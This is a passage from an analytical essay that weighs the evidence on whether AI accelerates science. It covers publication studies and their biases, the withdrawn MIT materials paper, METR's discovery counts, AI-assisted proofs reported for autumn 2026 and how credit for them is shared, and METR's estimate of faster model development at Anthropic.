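The study also reports that AI users became project leaders 1.37 years sooner, after 7.3 years instead of 8.7. Part of this gap may come from which careers the study included. Hao and colleagues left out everyone who was still publishing after 2022, because they could not yet tell how those careers would end. Someone who started in 2012 could therefore enter the data only by becoming a leader and leaving science within about ten years, while someone who started in 1985 could have taken 25 years to become a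 leader. Since AI users are concentrated in recent decades, the data would include too few of those who took a long time to become leaders.

### A matched study of social scientists

In *Can GenAI Improve Academic Performance?*, Filimonovic, Rutzer and Wunsch (2025) followed researchers in the social sciences and psychology from 2021 to 2024. They started with 65 words and word stems that chatbots use unusually often, such as "delve" and "underscore", and kept those whose use had at least tripled between 2022 and 2024. They classed a researcher as an AI user if these words made up a larger share of the researcher's titles and abstracts in 2023–24 than in 2021–22.

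Filimonovic's team matched each of the 8,120 AI users with three non-users on number of papers in 2021 and 2022, journal ranking, career length, field, gender and country. They used difference-in-differences, with 2022 as the base year. They report that users' output rose by 15% in 2023 and 36% in 2024 relative to non-users. The average impact factor of the journals they published in rose by 1.3% in 2023 and 2.0% in 2024.

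The 36% is an increase of 0.36 in the logarithm of papers plus one, an outcome that allowed for years with no papers, so it is not quite a percentage rise in papers. For someone who would otherwise have published three papers, it means about 4.7 papers, a gain of 58%. That would be a very large effect for the writing tools of 2023 and 2024.

To check for parallel trends, the study compared how the output of users and matched non-users changed from 2021 to 2022 and found no significant difference. This is weak support, because the researchers had chosen non-users whose output in both years was similar to the users'. In the full sample, future users' output was already growing faster than non-users' before ChatGPT could have helped them. Their average rose by 16% between 2021 and 2022, from 2.87 papers to 3.34, while non-users' average rose by 7%, from 2.04 to 2.18.

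Matching can also create a gap between users and non-users. Non-users published an average of 2.2 papers in 2022, but the matched non-users averaged 3.2. Some of them were probably having an unusually good year, and their output would have tended to fall back afterwards regardless of AI use. Filimonovic and his co-authors found broadly similar gains without matching, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole result. But the unmatched comparison is also flawed, because the two groups had different earlier trends.

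A more serious problem is that the study used papers from 2023–24 both to identify AI users and to measure their output. Suppose 5% of papers contain one of the chosen words for reasons unrelated to AI. Someone who had never used those words before would have about a 10% chance of being classed as an AI user if they published two papers in 2023–24, and a 26% chance if they published six. People whose output happened to rise would therefore be more likely to count as AI users. Matching on earlier output does not remove this bias, which resembles the fault that Renault and colleagues found in the preprint study.

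Filimonovic and colleagues varied the word list, the definition of a user and the number of matches, and the estimates barely changed. In all of these checks, however, the definition of a user remained tied to later output. The researchers acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain, and recommend randomised trials. In Anthropic's trial with social scientists, described earlier, access to a coding agent led to more new projects but not more papers within six months. That trial tested a different tool over a shorter time, so it does not rule out a gain from AI writing tools, but it does not support one as large as 36%.

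### Detection errors and the pandemic

Text detectors miss some AI users and flag some non-users. Someone can use AI for coding or a literature search and leave no sign in the abstract, or edit AI text until it passes as their own. Other people may pick up words common in chatbot text without using a chatbot. If such errors were unrelated to output, they would mix users with non-users and mostly make AI's effect look too small. Errors that become more likely as people publish more make the effect look too large.

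Kusumegi and colleagues compared their detector with GPTZero, a commercial detector, and found a correlation of 0.64. A third method agreed much less, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.30, but still showed a rise in output after adoption. The detector labels every co-author of a flagged paper an adopter, although perhaps only one used AI. When the team counted only first and last authors, who usually do most of the writing, the gains were similar. These checks make it more credible that the detector responds to AI text, but the reported gains still depend on the date of the first flagged paper.

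The pandemic could also cause error, because 2021 and 2022 are unusual baseline years. Some scientists lost access to their laboratories, while others had time to write up old results. Difference-in-differences would not correct for a stronger recovery among AI users, which could occur if scientists who had fallen behind were especially keen to try AI.

Filimonovic's panel begins in 2021, so it has no pre-pandemic year for comparison. Earlier research that the study cites found that women's output suffered more than men's during the pandemic. The estimated gains from AI were similar for women and men, which is weak evidence that they don't reflect recovery from the pandemic. Kusumegi's panel begins in 2022 and covers authors selected by their output in 2018–21, which includes the worst of the disruption. The reply's tests on 2020–22 data found no gain, but that period covers the disruption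 more than the recovery. The pandemic matters less for Hao and colleagues' results because most of their data predate it.

### When papers get cheaper to write

Even a real rise in papers does not necessarily mean more research. If AI cuts the time it takes to write a paper, scientists may publish results they would not have written up before, or split one project into two papers.

*The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology* (2026) models this choice. AI makes a scientist's time more valuable, so spending another month improving an already publishable result becomes less worthwhile. The effect on the number of papers depends on which stage of research AI speeds up. If it mostly speeds up writing and analysis, scientists may publish a larger fraction of their investigations. If it helps them find the best projects quickly, they become choosier about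 which ones to develop. In both cases, the model predicts that scientists will polish each paper less.

Kusumegi and colleagues looked for changes in quality by checking which preprints from 2023 onwards had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing (longer sentences and words) was associated with a higher chance of acceptance among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference followed the same pattern. Complex prose used to be a rough sign of care and expertise, but AI seems to have made it easy for anyone to produce.

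This finding is evidence that a signal of quality has broken down, not that AI makes research worse. Peer review often takes more than a year, so many good preprints would not yet have been accepted. Reviewers may also mark down papers that sound as if a chatbot wrote them. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that a paper written with AI in 2024 represents as much work as the average paper from 2021.

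Research grants offer another check because the funder has already selected the project. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) found that US National Institutes of Health awards with more signs of AI writing led to more papers, but mostly not to highly cited ones. It found no significant link for National Science Foundation awards. The grants began in 2023 and 2024, so the study covers only their first year or two, and highly cited work may take longer to appear.

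By contrast, Filimonovic and colleagues found that AI users' papers appeared in slightly higher-ranked journals. But a journal's ranking is weak evidence about any single paper in it, and the study could not rule out that users had changed where they submitted their work.

### From a scientist's gain to a gain for science

Suppose a journal publishes 100 papers a year, 50 by AI users and 50 by non-users. AI helps users write more persuasive papers, so they now publish 60 and non-users publish 40. Users' output has risen by 20% and non-users' has fallen by 20%. Difference-in-differences gives a gain of 40 percentage points, but the journal still publishes 100 papers. This problem affects studies of journal articles more than studies of preprints, because a preprint repository has no fixed number of places. Citations, jobs and grants are also limited, so some scientists may gain them only because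 others lose them.

Co-authorship can also make scientists' individual gains add up to more than the increase in total papers. If AI leads scientists to join more of each other's projects, everyone's publication list gets longer even if the total number of papers stays the same. Kusumegi's team checked for this by crediting each of n authors with 1/n of a paper, and found similar gains. Field-wide submission counts avoid the problem but have no comparison group.

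AI could also change which questions people study. Hao and colleagues used a language model to place each paper in an abstract space where papers on similar topics are close together. They repeatedly drew 1,000 papers and measured the distance from the centre of the group to the farthest paper. This distance was typically 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for papers that didn't. Papers citing the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite each other.

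They describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science covers. But the 4.63% is a difference between two kinds of paper, not a change over time. Adding a cluster of AI papers narrows a field only if scientists give up other topics to write them, which the measure cannot detect. Papers that share a method may also score as similar because they share vocabulary. The more convincing evidence is that AI use was concentrated in topics with plentiful data, increasingly so in more recent periods. If AI papers help scientists' careers, scientists may neglect questions with little data.

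Kusumegi and colleagues found signs of broadening instead. After Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, people who reached arXiv through Bing opened 26% more books, relative to people who came through Google and to the weeks before. This comparison has an advantage over the one for output because Microsoft chose the date, so a scientist's productivity could not affect it. Both this result and Hao's could be true, since this one concerns what people read and Hao's concerns the topics of papers that use AI as a method.

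Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, avoided the problem of ambitious adopters by comparing proteins instead of scientists. AlphaFold, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the structures of proteins, and its predictions add most for proteins whose structures nobody had determined by experiment. Basic research on those proteins rose by 15–40% relative to research on proteins with already known structures. Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development had also increased.

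Even this result does not establish that total research increased. If scientists had been doing 100 studies on each kind of protein and moved 10 from the known to the unknown ones, there would be 110 studies of unknown proteins and 90 of known ones, a relative gain of 22% with no increase in the total. Directing effort to neglected proteins may be valuable, but it is a different benefit from faster science.

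*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined a decade of papers and found that many established trends in language, ways of reasoning and collaboration continued much as before after 2022. In *AI won’t fix a broken system*, Requarth compares speeding up research with AI to widening a road when the delay is at a tollbooth. If reviewers can handle only a limited number of papers, more manuscripts will lengthen the queue.

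### The withdrawn materials-discovery paper

For a few months, the most impressive evidence that AI speeds up science appeared to come from a paper posted in November 2024 by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It described the randomised introduction of an AI tool for discovering materials at a firm with more than 1,000 researchers. This design would have dealt with selection far better than any study of publication records. According to The Decoder, the paper reported that teams with AI produced 44% more new materials, filed 39% more patents and made 17% more product innovations.

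The paper spread quickly. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* records that *The Economist* and *The Wall Street Journal* covered it, and that the European Central Bank and the research service of the US Congress cited it. The prominent MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor praised it.

Acemoglu and Autor later took their concerns about the research to MIT. On 16 May 2025, the university announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the paper should be withdrawn from public discourse. It asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn and notified the journal considering it. MIT said privacy law prevented it from disclosing the outcome of its review, so the public does not know exactly what was wrong. Toner-Rodgers is no longer at MIT.

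Randomisation protects a comparison from selection effects only if someone carried it out and recorded the results honestly. Readers can't tell from a paper's text whether the data exist, even if they can judge whether the design would work. Some warning signs were visible, though. Months earlier, a writer for the Good Science Project had asked whether a first-year student without co-authors could have classified 3,000 sets of laboratory notes by hand, in several unfamiliar technical fields, while also doing so much other fieldwork.

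Outsiders could not check the results because the data came from a company that the paper did not name. By contrast, Renault and colleagues could rebuild the preprint study from arXiv's public records, even though the original team had not released its paper-level data. The preprint study had a weaker design, but other researchers found its main flaw and estimated how much difference it made.

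## Counts of discoveries and credit for single results

A count of papers is a poor measure of scientific discovery, because one paper may contain a major discovery and another almost nothing. In *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?*, METR researchers Cunningham and Rush (2026) tried to count the discoveries themselves, using public records of software vulnerabilities, solved mathematical problems and improvements in algorithms. They looked for a change of slope around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might become visible. Vulnerabilities had risen sharply and solved mathematical problems somewhat, while improvements in algorithms showed no clear change.

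Cunningham and Rush counted every discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI with it. Their count therefore includes AI-assisted work that was not labelled as such, but it also reflects everything else that changed at about the same time. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and Cunningham and Rush warn that mistakes probably remain. The count appeared in mid-August 2026, before the year's most important mathematical results.

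### Software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use to break into or disrupt a system. The table shows entries in public registers for four software producers. cURL transfers data over the internet, and OpenSSL encrypts it. The fourth column gives projections for all of 2026, based on the pace so far.

| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Entries that mention AI |
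|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to 24 June) | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to 5 August) | 11 times | 27 |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to 4 August) | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 (to 11 August) | 2.5 times | 26 |

Chance is very unlikely to explain rises this large, but the share due to AI is unclear. Without the entries that mention AI, the yearly rate is still about 2.5 times the 2025 level for Firefox and Microsoft, more than 3 times for OpenSSL and almost 5 times for cURL. Some of these unlabelled flaws were probably found with AI. Microsoft wrote in July 2026 that customers would see more security updates as AI helped defenders find more problems, yet only 1.3% of its entries mention AI. Crediting AI with the whole unlabelled rise would still be residual attribution. Fear of attackers using AI may also have led people to search harder with older methods.

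The labels can also overstate AI's role. For cURL, 14 of the 15 entries that mention AI do so only because the finder works for an AI security company, and may have found the flaw by hand. For OpenSSL, Cunningham and Rush could confirm AI's role in 18 of the 27.

Most of these flaws were presumably in the software before anyone reported them. A rise in the death statistics that came from better detection was a recording change, but here each detection is itself a discovery, so better searching produces a real rise in discoveries. The rise would be a recording change only if someone used the same figures to argue that software had become less safe.

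Lists of vulnerabilities that attackers have used grew much less than counts of reported vulnerabilities. The security company VulnCheck reported that its list of known exploited vulnerabilities grew 10% faster in the first half of 2026 than in the six months before, while the number of reported vulnerabilities rose by 45%. The ratio of exploited to reported vulnerabilities therefore fell by about a quarter.

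One possible reason is that a wider search turns up flaws that attackers would never have found or bothered with. The new flaws may also be less serious, since the more severe categories generally grew more slowly. cURL doesn't fit this pattern, because its flaws rated above "low" rose from 2 in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. But only 3 of those 14 mention AI, compared with 12 of the 22 rated low, so AI-labelled work on cURL has so far produced mostly minor findings.

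The number of exploited flaws may also be low because attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure. Or it may be low because AI helps defenders repair flaws before anyone attacks, which would be a sign of success. Researchers could partly separate these explanations by following each year's newly disclosed flaws for the same length of time, such as twelve months, and comparing the number of flaws that attackers used.

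### Mathematics up to August 2026

Mathematicians submitted 743 combinatorics papers to arXiv in July 2026, compared with 377 in January and an average of 368 a month in 2025. The timing fits well with AI being the cause, but AI has also made papers easier to write, so submissions can rise without a matching rise in discoveries.

Lists of open problems are better evidence, because someone chose the problems before knowing who would solve them. But most lists are too short, or contain problems too hard, to reveal a trend. Cunningham and Rush found three problems on such lists that people had solved with AI in 2026, counting half of a two-part problem as one. One was the Jacobian conjecture, from the mathematician Stephen Smale's 1998 list.

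Ben Green's list of 100 open problems has a steadier history. It had 13 dated solutions from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. Between the start of 2026 and mid-August there were three more, two of them found with AI. At the old rate we would expect 1.15 in that period, and chance alone would produce three or more about 11% of the time. This is only weak evidence that the rate has risen, and it would still be weak if AI had found all three.

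The mathematician Paul Erdős left many more problems than this, and the number solved each year rose in 2026, along with the number of solutions credited to AI. But the number solved had already risen in 2024, and Cunningham and Rush have no good explanation for that. Some of the people involved may have used AI, or the public website that tracks the problems may have drawn more people to work on them. If whatever caused the earlier rise continued into 2026, an analyst who used the years before 2024 as the baseline would give AI too much credit.

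The dates are also doubtful. Cunningham and Rush dated each solution by the year of the paper that the website cites for it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the site, warns against using it to judge how quickly people are solving the problems, because some solutions are decades older than their entries. An AI system that finds a forgotten solution in an old journal has done something useful but has not produced new mathematics.

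### Optimisation records

Cunningham and Rush tracked seven measures of algorithmic efficiency and found no clear change of slope in any of them. The best evidence comes from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. A tester plays 20,000 games between each version and one old opponent, always on the same machine, so faster computers cannot affect the result. Stockfish has gained around 50 points a year on the Elo scale of chess strength since 2013, with no sign of acceleration. Only one change in its records is credited to a language model, and that change made the program 0.6% faster.

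Other series had little chance of showing an effect. Gurobi, a company that makes software for scheduling and planning problems, measures the speed of each yearly release. The last four releases in the data brought gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6%, but the most recent came out in 2025, so the series cannot show what happened in 2026. The record for compressing a fixed portion of Wikipedia has not changed since October 2023, which could mean that AI doesn't help or that few people are trying.

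The lack of acceleration surprised Cunningham and Rush. In January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues had reported using AI to improve the best known results on all five optimisation problems they attempted, at trivial cost. Funding may explain the difference between fields. Anthropic announced in April that it would donate up to $100 million in AI credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and no comparable sum is known to have gone into chess programs. If vulnerability research received far more money, its steeper rise does not mean that AI is better at that kind of work.

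Public records may also miss much of the optimisation done inside AI companies, because a company that finds a cheaper way to train its models has good reason not to publish it. By contrast, someone who finds a flaw in a public program usually reports it so that the maintainers can fix it.

### The NanoGPT speed records

One of the seven series, the NanoGPT speedrun, comes closer to AI research. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight graphics chips. METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026) classified the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

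Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR judged all four to be shallow or moderate improvements on existing ideas. Most recent records set by people also fit that description, so four cases can't establish that agents' ideas are shallower than people's. One agent did find that the program had been silently ignoring a setting, which people had overlooked for months.

Much of the speed-up came from existing techniques rather than new discoveries. METR attributes a factor of 6.7 to techniques that contributors imported from elsewhere, 3.0 to ideas they adapted and 1.6 to ideas they invented for the contest. Because these factors multiply, shares of credit have to be calculated from their logarithms, which gives imported techniques about 55% of the progress and inventions about 14%. Most of the early records brought the contest up to date with what researchers already knew.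 An analyst who used that period as the background trend would expect too much of later contributors, whether people or AI.

By August, five records credited AI. Progress had nearly stopped between January and August 2025 and then resumed at a regular pace. Contributors may have used AI without saying so, in which case the five records would understate its contribution. But progress resumed four months before the date Cunningham and Rush had chosen, and in a contest with so few contributors, progress can pick up because one or two people take an interest.

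The records also leave out failed attempts by both people and agents, and the computing power the agents used. A team might need a thousand agent runs to get one improvement. And a trick that speeds up a very small model may do nothing for a large one.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

The mathematical part of the count was soon out of date. TechSpot reports in *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) that OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October 2026, released 722 papers by the model, in 372 groups. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

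More results followed in November:

- On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.
- On 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP. This conjecture from the late 1970s concerns two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed for the determinant grows moderately. The proofs establish that for the permanent it grows much faster.
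- On 24 November OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the problem of finding the best plan under a set of simple constraints. The number of arithmetic steps it needs does not depend on how many digits the numbers have.

One of the seven optimisation series, the matrix multiplication exponent, also changed. It describes how quickly the work of multiplying two large tables of numbers grows with their size. The best proved upper limit fell from 2.8074 in 1969 to 2.3755 in 1990, but only to 2.3713 by 2024. Cunningham and Rush saw no acceleration in August. In October OpenAI's model proved a limit of 2.25, a step about 50 times as large as the six improvements since 2010 combined. In November the model proved that no method can do better, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026). The series can no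 longer improve, so measuring its slope from now on would show no progress.

These results make a sharp rise in mathematical discovery hard to dispute, although a count by date would exaggerate how sudden it was, because OpenAI released hundreds of papers at once on 6 October and several of them are dated 23 September. The results also do not imply that software for practical optimisation has sped up. A better theoretical limit may help only with tables far larger than anyone uses, while measurements of Stockfish and Gurobi track programs that people run.

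It will become harder to tell which results involved AI. Aaronson mentions Yupan Liu's new quantum computing proof, which would have ranked among the best results in its field in 2025. Liu had used AI, but this had become so normal that nobody remarked on it. If mathematicians stop mentioning AI because everyone uses it, the share of discoveries labelled as AI-assisted could fall while AI's real contribution rises.

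### How many years earlier?

A natural measure of AI's contribution to a single result is how much sooner the result arrived. If AI found a proof in 2026, it brought the proof forward by one year if people would otherwise have found it in 2027, or by 74 years if they would have needed until 2100. However, as with a whole field, nobody can observe when the result would have come without AI.

The matrix multiplication exponent has a longer history of progress than most problems, so we can try extending its past trend. The best upper bound as of 2024 was 0.1213 above 2.25.

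| Period used for the trend | Fall per year | Year it would reach 2.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1969–90 | 0.0206 | 2030 |
| 1969–2024 | 0.0079 | 2039 |
| 1990–2024 | 0.0001 | about 3015 |

AI brought the result forward by an estimated 4 years, 13 years or almost a thousand years, depending on the period used. None of these estimates is very reliable, because progress on such problems comes in jumps. The last row is a more plausible description of the field AI entered than the first, but one clever idea from a person could have made it wrong.

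Most famous problems have no such series, so the only data is how long they have been open. A crude rule that goes back to Laplace gives a problem that has been open for n years an even chance of staying open for about n more. The Riemann hypothesis stood for 167 years, so the rule gives it an even chance of lasting until the 2190s without AI. The rule does not account for the growth in the number of mathematicians since 1859 or for recent advances on the problem.

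A long wait is also good evidence of difficulty only if people were trying to solve the problem. An obscure question may stay open just as long as a hard one because few people have read it. In the case of the minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point in a network, computer scientists had looked for decades for a method guaranteed to take time proportional to the size of the network. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, mentions that his wife, also a computer scientist, spent about two years on it.

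The last steps that people took without AI are often more informative than the problem's age. *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes those steps for several of OpenAI's October results. In one case, Erdős and Paul Turán had conjectured that any set of whole numbers that is dense enough, in a particular sense, contains evenly spaced sequences (such as 5, 11, 17, 23) of every length. Thomas Bloom and Olof Sisask proved this for sequences of three numbers in 2020. Gasarch thought people might manage four, but that anything longer was out of reach. OpenAI's model proved it for every length. Another of Erdős's conjectures concerns how few different distances a set of points can have between them. Tidor, Yu and Zakharov came very close to proving it in three dimensions in August 2026, so the October proof probably brought that case forward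 by much less. That proof also covered all higher dimensions, where the latest general result Gasarch lists was from 2008.

The 372 problems on which OpenAI's model made progress were probably easier, on average, than the other 3,600 or so, and may also have been the ones that people were closest to solving. This selection effect would make an estimate based on how long a typical open problem lasts too high for them.

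A forecast of when a discovery will be made cannot show how much AI sped it up if the forecast already allows for AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and in about 2035 just before the announcement. These forecasts were for a proof by anyone, including AI, so the nine-year gap between the last forecast and the actual proof measures how far AI's progress surprised the forecasters. Without AI, they would presumably have named a later date. The forecast moved several years earlier in the four months after July, most likely because of AI's other results, and some forecasters had not updated theirs at all. To estimate a date without AI, someone would have had to ask a separate question about it in advance.

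The answer also depends on which AI we imagine removing. Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs that VP ≠ VNP on the same day, using techniques that Aaronson thought were similar. Removing Anthropic's model would have delayed the first proof by a few hours, and removing OpenAI's would not have delayed it at all, but removing both might have delayed it by decades. The losses from removing each model separately therefore add up to almost nothing. When causes only work together, the separate losses add up to more than the loss from removing them all.

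A result can arrive early without being important. The best earlier deterministic method for spanning trees was so close to the ideal running time that the difference would never matter in practice, and a randomised method had already reached the ideal. AI may have brought the new algorithm forward by decades without saving anyone computing time. The algorithm's value lies in settling whether a deterministic method could reach the ideal, and in whatever other researchers can do with its ideas.

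A new question has no baseline. If AI proves a conjecture the day after someone thinks of it, no record exists to show how long the proof would have taken without AI. A good student might have needed a week, or the conjecture might have stayed open for a century. Most of science has this problem, because researchers work on questions that nobody asked ten years ago. We can judge AI's contribution best on famous conjectures, but they are a small and unusual part of research.

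### What people contributed

Alpöge's account is the best evidence about who did what in the Riemann proof. He had hoped to work on the problem since he was a student, and had learned a wide range of techniques to prepare. He writes that he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and that he guided the search to a similar situation in the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He expects one of Claude's suggestions, about how long a certain chain of constructions should be, to astonish other mathematicians. He admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics in the final argument, which would have made it very hard for him to complete alone.

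Other contributions came from outside the partnership. The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a simpler result related to the hypothesis. Alpöge recognised part of that method in a paper from OpenAI. His timeline runs from 6 October, the day of OpenAI's release, to 16 November, the day of the proof of a more general version of the hypothesis. If removing any one of Alpöge, Claude or OpenAI's paper would have prevented the proof from coming that month, a test that removes one cause at a time would give each of them all the credit.

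In an earlier attempt, an Anthropic employee who was not a mathematician asked Claude to work on the hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude did not prove it, but Anthropic reports that it found a lesser result. A later attempt succeeded with an expert, Alpöge, guiding the search. This rough comparison fits the view that Alpöge's guidance was essential but doesn't establish it, because OpenAI had published useful ideas between the two attempts and Claude may also have improved.

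Alpöge wrote his account soon after the event, and he works for the company that makes Claude. Claude compiled the timeline, and Alpöge warns that his summary of the parts he understands least might make no sense. A record of their full exchange would be better evidence because it would show who suggested each step and when. But it could not show what Alpöge would have thought of next without Claude's answers.

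People contributed much less to the spanning tree result. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) presents the algorithm that Aaronson's wife and others had sought. The three computer scientists state that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked, simplified and clarified the argument. Their statement is fairly credible because researchers build their reputations on their ideas, and these three gave up credit for the main ones.

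OpenAI makes a similar claim about ten results from August 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* states that the company's model produced the mathematical arguments, while people helped prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs. OpenAI considers it misleading to claim human authorship for a proof that AI generated entirely. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. OpenAI sells AI and so gains from such claims, and it published the prompts for only ten of the October proofs. Along with the linear programming algorithm, it released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one must follow to get from one corner of a many-dimensional shape to another. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch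 Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the company has not disclosed what it asked the model to do for that disproof or how much people steered the result.

Cunningham and Rush point out that even a plain prompt can rely on expertise it doesn't show. Somebody chose a problem that was worth solving and that the model had some chance of solving, and somebody trained the model on the work of earlier mathematicians. Whether to count these contributions depends on the purpose of the measurement. A university deciding whether it still needs experts to guide the search should leave out the training, because that work is already done whatever it decides.

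### Failed attempts

When OpenAI announced its ten results in August, it said finding the solutions cost roughly $2,000. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, read this as up to $2,000 per problem and noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that Noam Brown of OpenAI acknowledged the company had tried other major problems without success.

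Unreported failures matter less in mathematics than in medicine. If a company tests 20 useless drugs and publishes only the best result, that result is probably a fluke. A correct proof is still correct however many attempts failed before it. But estimating the cost of a solution, or the chance that AI will solve the next problem, requires counting the failures.

OpenAI was more open in October, when it promised statistics on the number of problems attempted in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* and gave the average computing time per result as about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. With about 4,000 problems attempted and 372 groups of results, the success rate was 9%, or 6% if we count only the problems OpenAI considered fully solved. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each full solution cost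 about 17 times the estimate, or between $1,700 and $17,000. That is still very little for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve.

The success rate depends on which problems go into the denominator. OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%, and the later rate of 9% doesn't imply that its model had become worse, because the 4,000 problems may have been much harder. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the 9% how the model compares with people. Mathematicians don't publish their failures either, and there would be no public record of two years of work on spanning trees if Aaronson had not mentioned it.

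A test with a fixed set of problems avoids this. In First Proof, AI systems attempted ten research problems they could not have seen before. Castelvecchi (2026) reported in June, in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*, that the best system solved six. The autumn's results have made that score out of date, but the four failures are on record, and a newer model could attempt ten new problems under the same conditions.

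## Whether AI explains faster progress at AI companies

AI companies also use benchmarks to track the progress of their own models. Epoch AI's index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines many benchmark scores into one scale, so people can compare models that weren't tested on the same benchmarks. On Anthropic's own version, the AECI, the company's models have improved almost twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Its researchers have come to rely much more on AI over the same period, but the company has also hired people, acquired more computing power and changed how it trains models.

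### The assessment at Anthropic

The estimate comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, headcount, AI use and training compute (the computing power used to train models), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

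METR estimated that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The blogger dprkay redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and put the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies roughly 15 points a year before October 2025.

That interval covers only the noise in one version of the analysis. Other versions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The first reason would cast doubt on the baseline, while the second would make 1.9 the better guide to Anthropic's progress.

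Scores for single models are imprecise too. Epoch AI gives the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 134.3 on the public index, with an interval of 129.9 to 138.7. If AECI scores are about as uncertain, one model's margin of error equals about seven months of progress at Anthropic's old pace. A trend through many models is more reliable, but a few inaccurate scores near the break could still change the slopes on both sides of it.

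METR concluded from AECI and other evidence that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on "well-specified tasks", though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the acceleration may not extend to messier work. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's own staff had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that their expectations biased them toward finding one.

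### AI's share of the acceleration

METR guessed that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but called this estimate substantially uncertain. It also thought that other factors had probably contributed to the faster pace in late 2025.

An 80% share of the acceleration is much less than 80% of the progress. If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the acceleration is 0.9, and AI's part of it is 0.72. Without AI the pace would be 1.18, so AI accounts for about 38% of current progress. The table shows how this percentage depends on the estimates of the acceleration and of AI's share of it.

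| Pace compared with the old one | AI's share of the acceleration | Pace without AI | Uplift from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 80% | 1.18 | 1.6 times |
| 1.9 | 50% | 1.45 | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 | 80% | 1.08 | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 | 50% | 1.20 | 1.2 times |

These figures are based on the assumptions that AI contributed nothing before October 2025 and that the total acceleration is the sum of each cause's separate effect. If AI and computing power together speed up progress by more than the sum of their separate effects, there is no single correct way to divide the acceleration between them.

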